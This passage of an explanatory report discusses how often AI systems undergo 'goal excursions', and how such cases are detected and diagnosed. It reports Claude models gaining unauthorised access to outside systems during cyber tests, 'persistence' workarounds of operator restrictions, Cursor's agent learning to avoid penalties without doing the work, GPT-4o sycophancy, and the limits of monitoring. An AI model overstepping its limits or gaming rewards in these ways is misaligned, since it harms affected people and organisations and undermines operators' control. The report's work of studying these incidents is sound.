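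None of these systems is known to have returned to acceptable behaviour on its own. The developers reversed the changes to the chatbots, and the agents stopped when their runs ended. The cases therefore provide no estimate of how long an excursion would last in a system that kept running and learning without intervention.

### Products that learn from use

ChatGPT learned from users' ratings only when OpenAI trained a new version. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a little under a year, or about one every ten weeks. Cursor's coding agent can get a new version about every five hours, and at least twice it learned to avoid penalties instead of doing the work.

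Both companies found that a model can earn the reward without providing what the reward is supposed to measure. Cursor's shorter cycle lets it release a corrected version on the same day, but a fault can also enter several later versions before anyone notices it. If Cursor took three days to notice a problem, as OpenAI did, it could release about 14 more versions in that time, each learning partly from users' reactions to the faulty ones before it.

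Going back to the last good version would then discard about three days of learning, including useful changes. If Cursor kept the interactions from those days for training, the fault might also return. To exclude data from the faulty period, a company needs to know which version produced each interaction. These points are inferred from Cursor's training cycle and don't describe how the company handles rollbacks.

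A lack of data is unlikely to limit detection in such products, but a company can miss a large change in behaviour if it does not know what to measure. Each of Cursor's cycles collects billions of tokens. At that volume, even the weaker signal in the earlier CUSUM example, which took 276 actions to detect, would show up almost immediately. OpenAI also had a great deal of data, but no release test for sycophancy.

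### Why there is no reliable rate

Anthropic's October report cannot be used to calculate how often excursions occur, because it gives neither the number of excursions nor the number of occasions on which one could have occurred. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that it omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared.

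Where figures exist, they differ enormously. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%). These actions affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate for that test could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's generally released models.

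At the other extreme, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, a rate of one in 120 million. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to reach the second stage of the search, and the rate among those is one in 2.3 million. All four occurred in tests built by the same partner, in which Claude's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

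A test designed to provoke hacking overstates the danger in ordinary use, while a count of all transcripts includes many in which the model had no chance to do harm. Neither measures how often a system that learns from its users would have a goal excursion.

### Episodes that nobody noticed

Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the four incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth, an unauthorised intrusion in January 2026. The intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months, until Anthropic came across that set in August while assembling material for METR.

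The wider search found all four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is some evidence that it can detect incidents of that type. It may still have missed subtler harm, especially because Claude itself reviewed the transcripts in the second stage and may share the faults and blind spots of the model under review.

Anthropic found most of the less serious cases in its October report only after it widened its review again, and the review was still going on that month. The number of known cases therefore depends partly on how hard a company looks. A company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds may appear to have a worse record than one that does neither.

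Even a perfect search for harmful acts would miss an excursion in which the system had no opportunity to do harm.

### Changed goals or ordinary error

A harmful act is not by itself evidence of a goal excursion. Anthropic thinks Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the police tip as example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. This is plausible, since the model's job was to carry out example tasks and it had no rule against submitting forms. If so, the cause was poor judgement and an incomplete instruction, and the model's goals may have been the same before and after.

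Most of the other actions in the October report are examples of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The model was acting on a wrong goal if the right one includes staying within the operator's limits. If the right goal is only to finish the task, the model pursued it too hard.

Researchers can test whether a mistaken belief explains an action by correcting the belief and running the situation again. Anthropic did this with a transcript from one of the four intrusions, making it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so a false belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain the behaviour. The test does not show that the model's goals had changed, either. In the original incidents, the models kept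 trying to solve their assigned exercises, except in some cases where they tried to end the task. They may have had a tendency to take such actions since training and lacked only the opportunity.

The Hugging Face attack is similarly ambiguous. Reading the message board may have given agents a new aim or shown them a new way to pursue one they already had. To investigate, researchers could run copies of the same agents on the same impossible exercises in a sealed environment, some with the board and some without it. If only the agents with the board attacked outside systems, that would show the board mattered. To find out whether it had changed their goals, researchers would then have to give the agents a different task without the board and see whether the behaviour continued.

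Experiments like these require more access than outsiders usually get. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how they influenced the behaviour.

Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, although they say such agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers say the report notes any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

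*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.
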